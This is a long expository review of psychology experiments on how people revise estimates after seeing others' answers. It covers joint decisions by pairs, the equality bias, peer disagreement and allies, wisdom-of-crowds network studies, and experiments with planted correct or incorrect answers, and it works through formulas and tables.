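In all these experiments, people revised their own answers. In 2010, Bahrami and colleagues studied pairs who had to agree on a single answer. As *Joint perceptual decision-making* describes the task, two people sat in a dark room with separate screens and saw two brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had a stronger contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display they thought contained it. If they disagreed, they discussed it for as long as they liked and chose a joint answer.

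Pairs with similar ability were more accurate together than their better member was alone. According to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, pairs in which one person was much less sensitive to the contrast than the other lacked this advantage. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* puts the threshold at the point where the weaker person's sensitivity is about 0.4 times the stronger person's.

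Bahrami and colleagues explained this with a model in which people tell each other how confident they are. Confidence depends on how strong the difference looked and how reliable the person's perception is, and the listener can't separate the two. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* gives the resulting formula, where s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities:

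pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Dividing this by the stronger person's sensitivity shows that the pair does better than that person only if the ratio of the weaker person's sensitivity to the stronger person's is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. This is very close to the dividing line in the experiment.

The formula for the best weights helps explain the loss. If we treat sensitivity as 1 divided by a person's typical error, partners who share their confidence weight each person's impression in proportion to that person's sensitivity. The best weights are proportional to the square of sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the error variance. The less accurate partner therefore has too much influence, even when both report their confidence honestly. For example, someone whose typical error is twice their partner's gets a weight of 0.33 instead of 0.20.

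The table shows the pair's sensitivity as a multiple of the stronger person's, assuming the two people's errors are independent. The last column weights both people's impressions equally.

| Weaker person's sensitivity, relative to the stronger | Best weights | Sharing confidence | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
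| 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

Sharing confidence works almost perfectly for partners of similar ability, and weighting their answers equally works nearly as well. Someone with a much weaker partner would do better alone than under either rule.

The model also roughly predicts the gains in *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*. The average ratio of sensitivities was 0.70 in one age group and 0.76 in the other, so sharing confidence should have made pairs 20% and 24% more sensitive than their better member. The actual gains were 13% and 25%.

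How partners express confidence also matters. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that when pairs expressed confidence through a non-verbal system supplied by the experimenters, a weaker partner no longer put the pair at a disadvantage. But partners of similar ability gained less from this system than from talking freely. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) cites experiments by Koriat in which pairs relied on confidence even when it was misleading, and did worse together than alone.

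### Partners of unequal skill

Pairs also give the weaker person too much influence when they can see who is better. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and others reported this "equality bias" in a 2015 paper, *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes the experiment, in which 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs. In each of 256 rounds, a faint target appeared in one of two intervals, and each man privately chose an interval and rated his confidence. When the two disagreed, the experimenters picked one of them at random to make the joint decision.

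| Person making the decision | How often the partner was right | How often he followed the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better partner | About 30% | More than 40% |
| Weaker partner | About 70% | About 50% |

These figures apply to disagreements, in which exactly one of the two partners must be right. The better partners followed the weaker ones too often, and the weaker partners followed the better ones too rarely. The researchers found no significant differences between the three countries.

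Following a partner as often as he is right is not necessarily the best policy. Someone who knows only that his partner is right in 30% of disagreements should never follow him, and the joint answer will then be correct in 70% of them. If he follows his partner in a random 30% of disagreements, the joint answer will be correct in only 58%. The 30% benchmark makes sense only if people can tell when the weaker partner is right.

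The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much the equality bias could reduce accuracy. If pairs always used the better partner's answer when they disagreed, they would be correct 70% of the time. This falls to 54% if the better partner follows the weaker one in a random 40% of disagreements, and to 50% if the weaker partner follows the better one only half the time. The real loss was probably smaller, because people do not choose at random and can often sense when they are guessing.

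The bias continued when the men could see how well each of them was doing, when the experimenters secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when correct decisions earned money. So neither ignorance of who was better nor lack of effort seems to explain it.

One reason, according to Medical Xpress, may be that people do not want sole responsibility for a mistake. Another may be that they want to avoid excluding their partner and being excluded themselves. *Making better decisions in groups* adds a third, the wish to avoid conflict. It also notes that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

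### Deciding alone and deciding together

The equality bias seems to conflict with egocentric discounting only for the better partners in these pairs, who gave the other person too much weight. The weaker partners relied on themselves too much, as egocentric discounting predicts.

The better partners were also doing a different task from most judges. A judge who privately keeps their own estimate doesn't affect the advisor. In a joint decision, keeping your own answer means overruling your partner on a shared answer, so courtesy and shared responsibility matter more. In the experiments with adolescents, people chose their own answer in 47% to 49% of the joint decisions, so there was no sign of a general preference for their own answers.

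In both kinds of task, people seem to respond too little to differences in skill, as the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues suggested for people who revise alone. People who revise alone also lean toward their own answer, which can hide that they sometimes give a poor advisor too much weight.

Only the better partner should rely more on their own answer, so making everyone more self-reliant would not solve the problem. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes an earlier experiment in which testosterone made both partners favour their own answers more. This corrected the better partner's bias but worsened the weaker partner's, and the pairs gained less from working together.

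Pairs may do better if they talk before either person has settled on an answer. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, pairs that first decided privately gave the less reliable partner too much credit. When they instead negotiated a joint answer from the start, the more reliable partner dominated and performance improved. Writing down a first answer helped Deutsch and Gerard's students resist a wrong majority, but here an initial private decision seems to have made it harder for pairs to use the better partner's judgment.

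## Three peers who disagree

Most advice experiments show participants a single estimate or an average. As *How wise is the crowd?* (2025) points out, this means they can't test whether people give more weight to answers that agree with each other. In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* (2020), Molleman, Tump and colleagues showed participants three separate estimates at once. Participants moved about a third of the way toward the average of the three. If they had given their own estimate and the other three equal weight, they would have moved three quarters of the way.

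### Four arrangements with the same average

Ninety-five Americans did an animal-counting task like the one in Gradassi and colleagues' experiment, but saw the estimates of three earlier participants before revising their own. They were paid for accuracy and received no feedback during the task.

In 20 of the 30 rounds, the computer chose three peers whose estimates fit one of four arrangements. The peers' estimates were always on the same side of the participant's estimate as the true answer, and their average was always the same relative distance from the participant's estimate. The arrangements differed only in how the peers' estimates were spread and clustered. The peers' estimates in the table are invented for someone who first says 60, but the shifts are the means that Molleman and colleagues report.

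| Arrangement | Peers' estimates (example) | Mean shift toward their average | Final estimate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | 78, 80, 82 | 42% | 68.4 |
| Evenly spread out | 64, 80, 96 | 29% | 65.8 |
| Two fairly near, one far | 72, 72, 96 | 37% | 67.4 |
| One near, two far | 64, 88, 88 | 28% | 65.6 |

The peers' estimates average 80 in every row, so someone who weights all four estimates equally always ends at (60 + 3 × 80)/4, or 75, which is 75% of the way from 60 to 80.

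Participants moved less when the peers disagreed with each other. Disagreement is a weak reason to move less, because it mostly shows that the picture was hard to judge, and it was just as hard for the participant. When the three peers agree closely, the participant's own estimate is the outlier, and moving more than 75% may even be justified.

People moved further when the peers said 72, 72 and 96 than when they said 64, 88 and 88, so disagreement alone doesn't explain the results. The difference is that in the second case one peer nearly agreed with the participant's estimate of 60. Participants with such an ally more often kept their own estimate or adopted the ally's, which moved them only 20% of the way to the peers' average. Without an ally, they more often compromised, moving toward the nearest peer's estimate but rarely past it.

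Having one peer who agrees is a weak reason for a participant to keep their estimate. In the last row of the table, the participant and one peer say about 60 while the other two peers say 88, and the participant has no reason to think that their own pair is right. Either of the peers who said 88 could give the same reason for staying at 88.

An ally may have helped Asch's students by making it less embarrassing to contradict the group aloud. People in this study answered on a computer for money, so the agreement itself seems to have reassured them.

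### A model of the revisions

Molleman and colleagues describe these responses with a model that resembles the dual hurdle model. The participant keeps the first estimate, adopts the nearest peer's estimate or compromises, with probabilities that depend on how far away the nearest peer's estimate is. A compromise is an average of the estimates, each weighted by the inverse of the error variance that the participant assigns to it. Participants assign a larger variance to a peer's estimate the further it is from their own and the further it is from the other peers' estimates.

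For example, suppose someone who said 60 sees 64, 88 and 88, and assigns variances of 1 to their own estimate, 1.5 to the near peer and 6 to each of the far ones. The compromise is

(60/1 + 64/1.5 + 88/6 + 88/6) / (1/1 + 1/1.5 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 66

which is a shift of 30%.

The researchers compared 16 versions of the model, one for every combination of keeping, adopting and the two kinds of weighting. Including each of these except adopting improved the fit, perhaps because a compromise can land on the nearest peer's number anyway. Participants favoured peers whose estimates were close to their own more strongly than peers whose estimates were close to each other. This is hard to justify for someone who wants to be accurate, because their own estimate is only one of four, so closeness to it should count no more than closeness to any of the others.

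The model also reproduces Schultze and colleagues' finding that a single advisor's advice had the most influence when it was moderately far from the person's own estimate.

Some people almost always compromised, while others always kept their own estimate. These differences were consistent across arrangements, with a correlation of at least 0.76 between people's average shifts in any two of them.

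Molleman and colleagues then used the model to simulate people who see ten peers. When half the peers agreed with a simulated person and half strongly disagreed, the person moved very little. In another simulation, people started between two equally large camps, slightly nearer to one. Those who strongly favoured peers close to themselves tended to move toward the nearer camp and away from the overall average. The researchers conclude that showing people a balanced set of views may not be enough to reduce polarization, and could make some people more extreme.

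These simulation results are less certain than the experimental ones. In the model, the chance of keeping one's estimate depends only on the nearest peer, so someone with one ally among ten peers is as likely to keep theirs as someone with one among three. That may be true, but nobody in the experiment saw more than three peers' estimates alongside their own.

### People who had not seen the picture

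The same participants also did five rounds in which they saw four peers' estimates but no picture. Their answers came close to the plain average of the four, with somewhat more weight on estimates that were near each other. So people can combine four conflicting estimates quite well, but they stop doing so when one is their own.

The calorie experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel show the same contrast. Students who did not know which food they were judging gave answers that were, on average, 84 to 91 calories from each of the six estimates they saw. Students who knew the food gave final answers only 27 calories from their own first estimate, but 96 to 106 from each of the other five.

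Someone who has seen the picture knows something extra, such as whether they counted most of the animals. This could justify relying on themselves more in some rounds and less in others, but not more on average, because the peers had seen the picture too.

### Dropping the farthest opinions

People who discount distant peers might be trying to remove outliers, which can be a good idea. Yaniv and Milyavsky tested this in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*. In their first experiment, 170 students dated 24 historical events, saw the answers of two, four or eight other students, drawn at random from 90 earlier answers, and then revised their own. However many advisors they had, students kept their first answer 38% to 40% of the time, although fewer than 5% of their first answers were correct.

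Yaniv and Milyavsky compared the revisions with several simple rules. One rule, "egocentric trimming", drops the answer farthest from the student's own and averages the rest. "Consensus trimming" drops the most extreme answer in the whole set, which may be the student's own. If a student dates the 1869 opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and four advisors say 1850, 1865, 1870 and 1875, egocentric trimming drops 1850 and gives 1879, while consensus trimming drops 1905 and gives 1865.

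The table shows the average errors in years.

| Answer | Two advisors | Four advisors | Eight advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's first answer | 70.4 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| Student's final answer | 51.7 | 50.2 | 47.8 |
| Drop the answer farthest from one's own | 55.3 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Drop the most extreme answer of all | 48.9 | 41.2 | 38.0 |
| Average of all answers | 46.9 | 42.8 | 40.7 |
| Median of all answers | 46.1 | 41.1 | 36.9 |

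With four or eight advisors, both the median and consensus trimming beat the plain average, because some students guess wildly. If one answer in ten is wildly wrong, a set of four answers contains at least one 34% of the time, and a set of eight 57% of the time.

Egocentric trimming came closest to what students did when they had four or eight advisors. With eight, dropping the two answers farthest from the student's own gave a date 29.0 years from the student's final answer on average, compared with 35.5 for averaging all the answers. That is still a poor fit, so students probably did not follow any one rule.

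With two advisors, the median fitted best. The median of three answers is the student's own if it lies between the advisors' answers, and otherwise it is the nearer advisor's. A student who either keeps their own answer or adopts the nearer advisor's can therefore look like one who takes the median, so the fit doesn't mean that students were more objective.

Another habit hurt the students' accuracy more than ignoring distant opinions did. With eight advisors, egocentric trimming is about as accurate as averaging all the estimates, but the error of the students' own revisions was more than seven years larger. Much of that loss probably came from the questions on which they kept their first answer, though they seem to have chosen these questions with some skill. If they had kept a random 40% of their first answers and averaged on the rest, their error would have been about 53 years instead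 of 47.8.

In a second experiment, 75 people saw two invented opinions, one near their own answer and one three times as far away. Yaniv and Milyavsky report that people gave their own answer a mean weight of 0.71, compared with 0.33 if they had weighted all three answers equally. This figure probably exaggerates how much people neglected the advice. On half of the questions, the two opinions lay on opposite sides of the person's answer, so a move toward the near opinion counted as a move away from the average. When both opinions lay on the same side, the mean weight was 0.54 or 0.63, depending on whether the advice pointed toward the truth or away from it.

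A regression gave average weights of 0.49 for people's own answer, 0.37 for the near opinion and 0.16 for the far one. These estimates are somewhat unstable because the three answers were correlated. They suggest that people gave the near opinion roughly an equal share, one third, and shifted weight from the far opinion to their own answer.

### One average or the separate estimates

If allies and disagreement among peers hold people back, seeing only the average should move people more than seeing the individual estimates, because an average hides both. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) tested this in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, with 216 people in groups of 12. The 42 questions ranged from the number of marbles in a jar to the number of stars in the Milky Way. After giving a first answer, people received information about the answers of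 one to eleven other group members. Some groups saw these answers in a sorted list, some saw them in an unsorted list, and others saw only their average, calculated on a logarithmic scale, and the number of answers it included.

People moved further toward the average than toward the middle of a list. When they saw an average, they also kept their first answer less often if the average was based on more answers. With lists, the number of answers hardly affected how often they kept their first answer. The table gives the fitted mean weights for people who changed their answer.

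| What people saw | One answer | Many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted list | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Sorted list | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Jayles and colleagues suggest that the lists had less influence because people could see how much the answers differed. A longer list is also more likely to include an answer that agrees with the participant's own, and in the animal task such agreement made people keep their first estimates.

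Effort may matter too. Finding the middle of eleven unsorted numbers is hard, and people gave more weight to longer lists only when the lists were sorted. But this comparison is uncertain, because the groups with sorted lists gave less weight even to a single answer, when all three displays contained the same information.

People moved further when they saw more answers, but this effect levelled off at about three to five answers. The best weight to put on an average keeps rising, from 0.75 for an average of three equally reliable people to 0.92 for an average of eleven. People moved further when they saw an average than when they saw a list of answers, but this did not make them noticeably more accurate individually.

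### How little the number of people counts

People know that groups are wiser than individuals. *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Mannes, 2009) reports four studies in which participants rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones. When participants revised their own estimates, they relied more on groups than on individuals but were "only modestly sensitive to group size".

Understanding the principle may not help much. In *Lay statistics and advice taking* (Fernandez Duque, 2019), 172 people guessed ages from photographs of faces and then revised their guesses after receiving advice. Whether the advice came from one person or three made only a small difference, and people who understood averaging better were no more sensitive to the number of advisers.

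In Gradassi and colleagues' animal task, people moved 37% of the way toward a single peer's estimate. With three peers, the mean shift across the four arrangements was 34%. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different methods to choose peers and Gradassi and colleagues also showed participants the peer's confidence. Still, the two extra peers do not seem to have added influence. A shift of 34% gives each of the three peers a weight of about 0.11 and the participant's own estimate a weight of 0.66, about six times as much.

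If everyone is equally reliable and makes independent errors, someone who moves 34% of the way toward the average of three peers keeps 0.66² + 0.34²/3, or 47%, of their original error variance. Weighting all four estimates equally would leave 25%. Averaging equally with just one peer would leave 50%, which is almost as good as the 34% move toward three.

The number of people has a clearer effect when they can all give the same answer. In *Majority rules*, Mercier and Morin (2019) review experiments in which people choose privately between a few options, and find that larger majorities often, but not always, have more influence. They propose that people respond to signs of a reliable majority that would have been available in our evolutionary past, and neglect more abstract information. The experiment with lists and averages fits this idea poorly, because people moved more when they saw an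 average and the number of answers behind it than when they saw the answers themselves. But the answers on a list disagree, so they don't look like a majority.

People might also suspect that their peers share errors. If the peers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other but none with the participant's, the best weight is 0.50 for one peer and only 0.64 for the average of eight, so it would be more reasonable to pay little attention to the number of peers. However, the participants in these experiments were the same kind of people as their peers and would probably share their errors. Mercier and Morin also found that people usually ignore correlations between informants unless they can see a specific cause, such as one person copying another.

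The neglect of numbers may not be specific to other people's opinions. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel compare it to experiments described by Ward Edwards in 1968, in which people revising their beliefs from statistical evidence needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one should have changed them. People in those experiments also began with a hypothesis, whereas the animal-counters who had not seen the picture had no opinion to defend and used all four estimates.

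## Crowds that see one another's estimates

Someone who moves a third of the way toward three peers' answers usually becomes more accurate, but in a real group the peers move too. The average of many independent estimates is often more accurate than most of the people who made them, because high and low errors cancel out. Researchers disagree about what happens to this effect, known as the wisdom of crowds, when people see one another's answers. Compromise brings the answers closer together, which usually makes individuals more accurate. It changes the crowd's average much less, unless some people move less than others or have their answers seen by more people.

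### Repeated averaging

The usual model of such a crowd comes from a 1974 paper by DeGroot, which Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, explains and builds on. In every round, each person moves part of the way toward the average of the estimates they can see:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × average of the estimates the person sees

This is the same weighted average as in a judge-advisor experiment, except that everyone is now both judge and advisor, and the process repeats.

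Suppose three people estimate 100, 200 and 600. Their mean is 300. If all three see the mean and move 30% of the way toward it, their new estimates are 160, 230 and 510, and the mean is still 300. The distances above and below a mean always cancel, so if everyone moves by the same fraction, the moves cancel too. After ten such rounds, all three estimates are within 9 of 300.

If the truth is 220, the mean is 80 too high both before and after the first round, but the average error of the three people's estimates falls from 173 to 120.

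The mean changes when people move by different fractions. If the person at 200 moves only 10% while the others move 40%, the estimates become 180, 210 and 480. The mean falls to 290, which is closer to the truth. If they continue in this way, they eventually agree on 250. In the long run, each person's influence on the outcome is proportional to 1/w, so the person who moves 10% counts four times as much as each of the others:

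(100 + 4 × 200 + 600) / 6 = 250

But if the person at 600 is the one who moves only 10%, the group ends up at 450. Stubborn people therefore help a crowd only if they tend to be closer to the truth than the rest.

### Twelve students and the Swiss border

The best-known evidence that social influence harms a crowd's estimates comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times.

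On two of the questions, the students saw the group's mean after each round. On two others, they saw a graph of everyone's earlier answers and a list of the latest ones. On the remaining two, they answered again without seeing any information about the others' answers. An answer within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 francs, less accurate answers earned less or nothing, and agreeing with the group earned nothing.

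The ordinary mean was a poor summary of these crowds' answers because a few students guessed far too high. There were 198 murders, but the mean of the first answers was 838. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, was 174. Across all questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than a student's first answer in 21.3% of cases, while the geometric mean was closer in 77.1%. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the crowd's error and diversity on a logarithmic scale.

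They concluded that influence undermined the wisdom of the crowd in three ways. Most directly, it made the students' answers much more alike without making the crowd's average significantly more accurate.

Influence also left the truth nearer the edge of the group's answers. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the 12 answers lay on each side of the truth and taking the smaller number. The score is 6 if the truth is in the middle and 0 if it lies outside the range. Groups whose members saw one another's answers scored about one point lower than groups whose members did not. This can mislead an outsider who consults the group, because 12 similar answers suggest that the truth is close by, even when all of them are too low.

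The students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last answers, and it rose more when they had seen other people's answers. Lorenz and colleagues call this a psychological trap, because agreement made people more certain even though the crowd's estimates had not improved.

That interpretation seems too harsh, since the students rated their confidence in their own answers, not in the crowd's average. A formula that Lorenz and colleagues themselves use suggests that their own answers had improved:

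squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

In the example with three people, the squared error of the mean is 6,400, which is the average squared error of the individual estimates (53,067) minus their diversity (46,667). After everyone moves 30% of the way toward the mean, it is still 6,400, now 29,267 minus 22,867. The individual estimates become more accurate on average, but the mean does not, because the average squared error and the diversity both fall by 23,800.

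Becker makes this argument and cites Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data, which confirmed that the students' individual errors fell. Some of their extra confidence was therefore justified, though they may still have been too sure.

### Forty people in a network

Everyone's estimates were equally visible in the Zurich groups, but in most real groups some people are much more visible than others. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) compared two kinds of network to find out how much this matters. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and placed most of them in networks of 40. In 13 of the networks, everyone was connected to four others. The other 13 were "stars", in which one person was connected to all the rest, who were connected only to that person. The remaining participants were in eight control groups of 40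 and saw nobody else's answers.

Participants looked at a picture and estimated a quantity, such as the number of sweets in a jar, the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Twice for each question, they then saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own. More accurate answers earned more money, up to $2.50 for an exact one.

In the DeGroot model, the person at the center of a star network has a large influence on the group. Suppose each of 40 people moves 30% of the way toward what they see. After one round, the central person's first answer makes up 31% of the group's mean, compared with 2.5% if everyone counted equally. If the group continues until it agrees, the central person's first answer makes up half of the result, and the other 39 people's first answers together make up the other half.

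The table shows the average error of the group's mean, in standard deviations of people's first answers. For the stars, it separates questions by whether the central person's first answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth.

| Group | Error before influence | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, central person on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
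| Star, central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control group, no influence | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In the equal networks, the error of the mean estimate fell by about 11% overall, and it fell in 12 of the 13 networks. The average individual error fell more, from 0.99 to 0.76. In the control groups, individual error fell only from 1.00 to 0.97, so people did not improve much just by thinking again.

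The stars made large gains or losses depending on who was in the middle. The central person's estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth on 30 questions and on the opposite side on 27, so a star was about as likely to hurt as to help. Choosing someone with a good record would hardly have helped, because people who were accurate on one kind of question were barely more accurate on another (the average correlations were about 0.03 and 0.04). That might be different in a group with real experts. A central person can help without being accurate, though. If the truth is 500, the group's mean is 400 and the central person says 700, that person is further from the truth than the mean is but still pulls the mean in the right direction.

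### Accurate people move less

If everyone in an equal network moved the same fraction of the way toward their neighbours' average, the mean would stay where it was. Becker and colleagues attribute the mean's improvement to more accurate people revising their answers less, even when they were equally far from their neighbours' average. The correlation between a person's error and the size of their revision was 0.25. Networks in which this correlation was stronger tended to improve more.

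The analysis compared each person's answers across questions and found that people moved less on the questions where they happened to be closer to the truth. The result therefore does not just reflect a difference between knowledgeable, stubborn people and ignorant, flexible ones. It fits Kelly's view that people can partly tell when they have reasoned well. Becker and colleagues also mention the more mundane possibility that people who concentrate on the picture make better estimates and pay less attention to anything else.

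Either way, the effect is small. Among answers that stayed between a person's own estimate and their neighbours' average, the mean weight was 0.37 in the first revision and 0.26 in the second. Becker and colleagues fitted a relationship in which someone whose answer is exactly right moves 26% of the way, and someone who is off by two standard deviations moves 36%. A rough calculation with normally distributed errors suggests that this would bring the mean about 0.04 standard deviations closer to the truth over two revisions, half of the 0.08 they observed. The calculation leaves out people who overshot or moved away from their neighbours, and they may account for some of the rest.

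The median can improve even if accuracy and stubbornness are unrelated. When people estimate a large number, most guess too low and a few guess very high, so the median is below the mean. Moving toward the mean then raises the median. In the example with estimates of 100, 200 and 600, the median rises from 200 to 230 after everyone moves 30% toward the mean. If the truth is 280, the median is now closer to it, although the mean has not changed. In the equal networks that estimated amounts such as calories, the distribution of answers should have allowed this improvement in 21 of 24 cases.

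### Whether the two experiments conflict

Lorenz and colleagues wrote that influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds, and Becker and colleagues found that it can improve it, but their data differ less than their conclusions. In both experiments, answers became much more alike and individuals became more accurate. The crowd's average also became more accurate in both, although the Lorenz paper mentions this only in a footnote, which reports that the error "slightly declines" under influence. Becker argues that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect the improvement that the DeGroot model predicts.

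The harm that Lorenz and colleagues describe also seems to be present in Becker and colleagues' networks. In the equal networks, the crowd's average improved slightly over two revisions, but the truth ended up closer to the edge of the crowd's answers. At first, the mean was 0.70 standard deviations from the truth and the answers had a spread of 0.96, so the truth was about 0.7 spreads from the centre. After the revisions, the error was 0.62 but the spread was only 0.55, which puts the truth 1.1 spreads from the centre. If the answers were normally distributed, the share of people on the far side of the truth would fall from 23% to 13%.

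Whether influence is harmful depends on what someone wants from the crowd. A member who needs a good answer benefits from seeing the others' answers. An outsider who needs only a single number can probably use the average from before or after members see one another's answers, since the two are similar unless someone in the group has too much influence. But an outsider who also wants to know how uncertain the answer is should look at the first answers, because the later ones agree much more than their accuracy justifies. First answers are easy to collect and save before a discussion.

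In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) use both mathematics and data to continue this work on how networks affect individuals and crowds.

Centola's (2022) review, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls network centralization, or how unequally connected people are, the key network property for the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of centralization also depends on how people's first estimates are distributed.

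In the Zurich data, the ordinary mean of the first answers was further from the truth than a student's own answer in almost four cases out of five. In a crowd like that, moving toward one randomly chosen person would often be better than moving toward the mean, because the mean includes every wild guess, and most people did not make one. On questions where errors are spread evenly around the truth, the mean is usually the better target.

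### Using stubbornness to find the better-informed

If accurate people move less, researchers could use people's revisions to judge whose first answers to trust. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, tried this on the Zurich data. They calculated each student's weight on a logarithmic scale, removed the students who had moved furthest, and took the geometric mean of the remaining students' first answers. They used the revised answers only to decide which students to remove.

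The method gave better answers than the whole crowd on four of the six questions. No distinct group of resistant people emerged on the other two, which were about murders and new residents of Zurich.

| Question | Truth | Whole crowd | People who resisted influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the border with Italy (km) | 734 | 302 | 714 |
| Registered rapes, 2006 | 639 | 257 | 624 |
| Registered assaults, 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 | 6,170 or 6,654 |
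| People per square kilometre | 184 | 115 | 171 to 177 |

The paper gives two different figures for assaults. The estimates for population density come from a second method, which looks for clusters of people with similar answers and weights.

Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that people who resisted had used a better method to reach their answers. A straight line between the ends of the Swiss–Italian border is 288 km long, but the real border winds through the Alps. The students who moved furthest had typically answered about 216 km, as if they had imagined a straight line. Those who resisted may have thought about the border's shape, which would have given them good reason to ignore much lower numbers. Yaniv explains egocentric discounting in a similar way, arguing that people trust their own answers because they know the reasons for them.

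Students' confidence ratings did not work as a substitute. Most students, including most of those who resisted influence, gave low ratings, and the ratings explained only about 3% of the variation in how far people moved. The students who resisted were also mostly different people from one question to the next. So how people respond to others' answers may reveal knowledge that they do not report when asked how sure they are.

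These results are promising, but they are less secure than the small errors in the table suggest. Madirolas and de Polavieja developed seven variants of their method on the same data they used to test it. The crowd also guessed far too low on all four questions, so any method that happened to favour people with higher answers would have looked good. The experiment itself may have led the method to favour these people. On some questions the students saw the ordinary mean, which a few huge guesses had inflated. Students with high answers were closer to that mean, so they may have had less reason to move, and they were also closer to the truth. A fair test would fix the method in advance and use questions on which people tend to guess too high.

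The reanalysis also shows again that an average weight can be misleading. When students saw everyone's answers, the spread on the logarithmic scale fell to 68% of its original value. Madirolas and de Polavieja's model translates this into a weight of 0.53, as if 53% of people had adopted the group's central answer and the others had kept their own. If everyone had moved by the same fraction, a weight of 0.32 would have been enough. The actual weights had peaks at 0 and 1, with many people in between, so the students' behavior probably fell between these two descriptions.

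### Planting the right answer

In ordinary groups, good information is mixed with everyone's errors, and nobody controls how much of it there is. In their 2017 experiments in France and Japan, Jayles and colleagues controlled the amount by adding virtual participants who gave the correct answer. People took part in sequences of 20. Each person gave a first estimate, saw the geometric mean of the last one or three final answers in the sequence, and then gave a final estimate, which could influence the people who came next. The virtual participants made up 0%, 20%, 43% or 80% of the sequence.

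The median weight was 0.34. Jayles and colleagues sorted responses into five types. People kept their own estimate, compromised, or adopted the number they saw, but they also sometimes moved away from that number or overshot it. Overshooting was too common to ignore.

People were fairly consistent in how they responded. Jayles and colleagues used the first 24 questions to find the quarter of participants who stayed closest to their own answers and the quarter who came closest to the numbers they saw. On the last five questions, the first group kept their own answers about seven times as often as they adopted the number they saw. The second group also kept their own answers more often than they adopted the other number, but less than twice as often.

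Without planted answers, the crowd's median did not become noticeably more accurate, much as in Zurich. As the share of planted answers grew, both the median and the typical individual improved. The effect on each person depended on how they responded:

- People who kept their answers were the most accurate to begin with, but could not improve.
- People who adopted or overshot the number they saw began as the least accurate. When at least 43% of the sequence was planted, they finished as the most accurate.
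- People who compromised improved steadily as the share of planted answers grew, and overtook those who kept their answers at 43%.
- People who moved away from the number they saw became less accurate.

Copying worked better than compromise in this experiment because 80% of the answers people saw were exactly right. Those who copied were almost perfectly accurate. But they had no way of knowing how good the answers were, and copying would have given them no protection if the answers had been bad.

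### Planting wrong answers

In *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, the same laboratory (Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues, 2020) then asked 180 people 32 questions about objects in pictures, city populations, everyday facts and extreme events in nature. The design was the same, except that the planted participants, who made up 20% or 43% of some sequences, gave wrong answers. On a question with a typical spread of estimates, the wrong answers ranged from about an eighth of the true value to about 24 times it.

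The crowd's median and the typical individual became more accurate under almost all of these conditions. Accuracy improved most when the planted answers were too high, not when they were closest to the truth.

Seeing a number that is too high can leave people close to the truth, because they tend to underestimate large quantities and most move only part of the way toward the number they see. In this experiment, the median estimate before people saw anyone else's answer was roughly half the true value. In the following example, the truth is 1,000, and someone who first says 250 either keeps that answer, moves 34% of the way toward the number they see on a logarithmic scale, or adopts that number.

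| Number the person sees | Keep | Move 34% | Adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 250 | 154 | 60 |
| 1,000 (the truth) | 250 | 401 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 250 | 642 | 4,000 |
| 15,000 | 250 | 1,006 | 15,000 |

Someone who compromises does better after seeing 4,000 than after seeing the truth, and does best after seeing 15,000, which is 15 times too high. People who compromise move only part of the way toward the number they see, so an exaggerated number can bring them closer to the truth than the true number would. But someone who adopts 15,000 ends up much further off than before.

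In the experiment, people who compromised became more accurate in every condition except the one where 43% of participants were planted and gave the lowest answers. Those who kept their estimates were again slightly more accurate at the start and did not improve. These two responses made up about 91% of the total. Too few people adopted the other number to explain the results, or to show how much copying would have hurt accuracy. The case for compromise is therefore that it works tolerably well with good or bad information, while copying works best only when the information is good.

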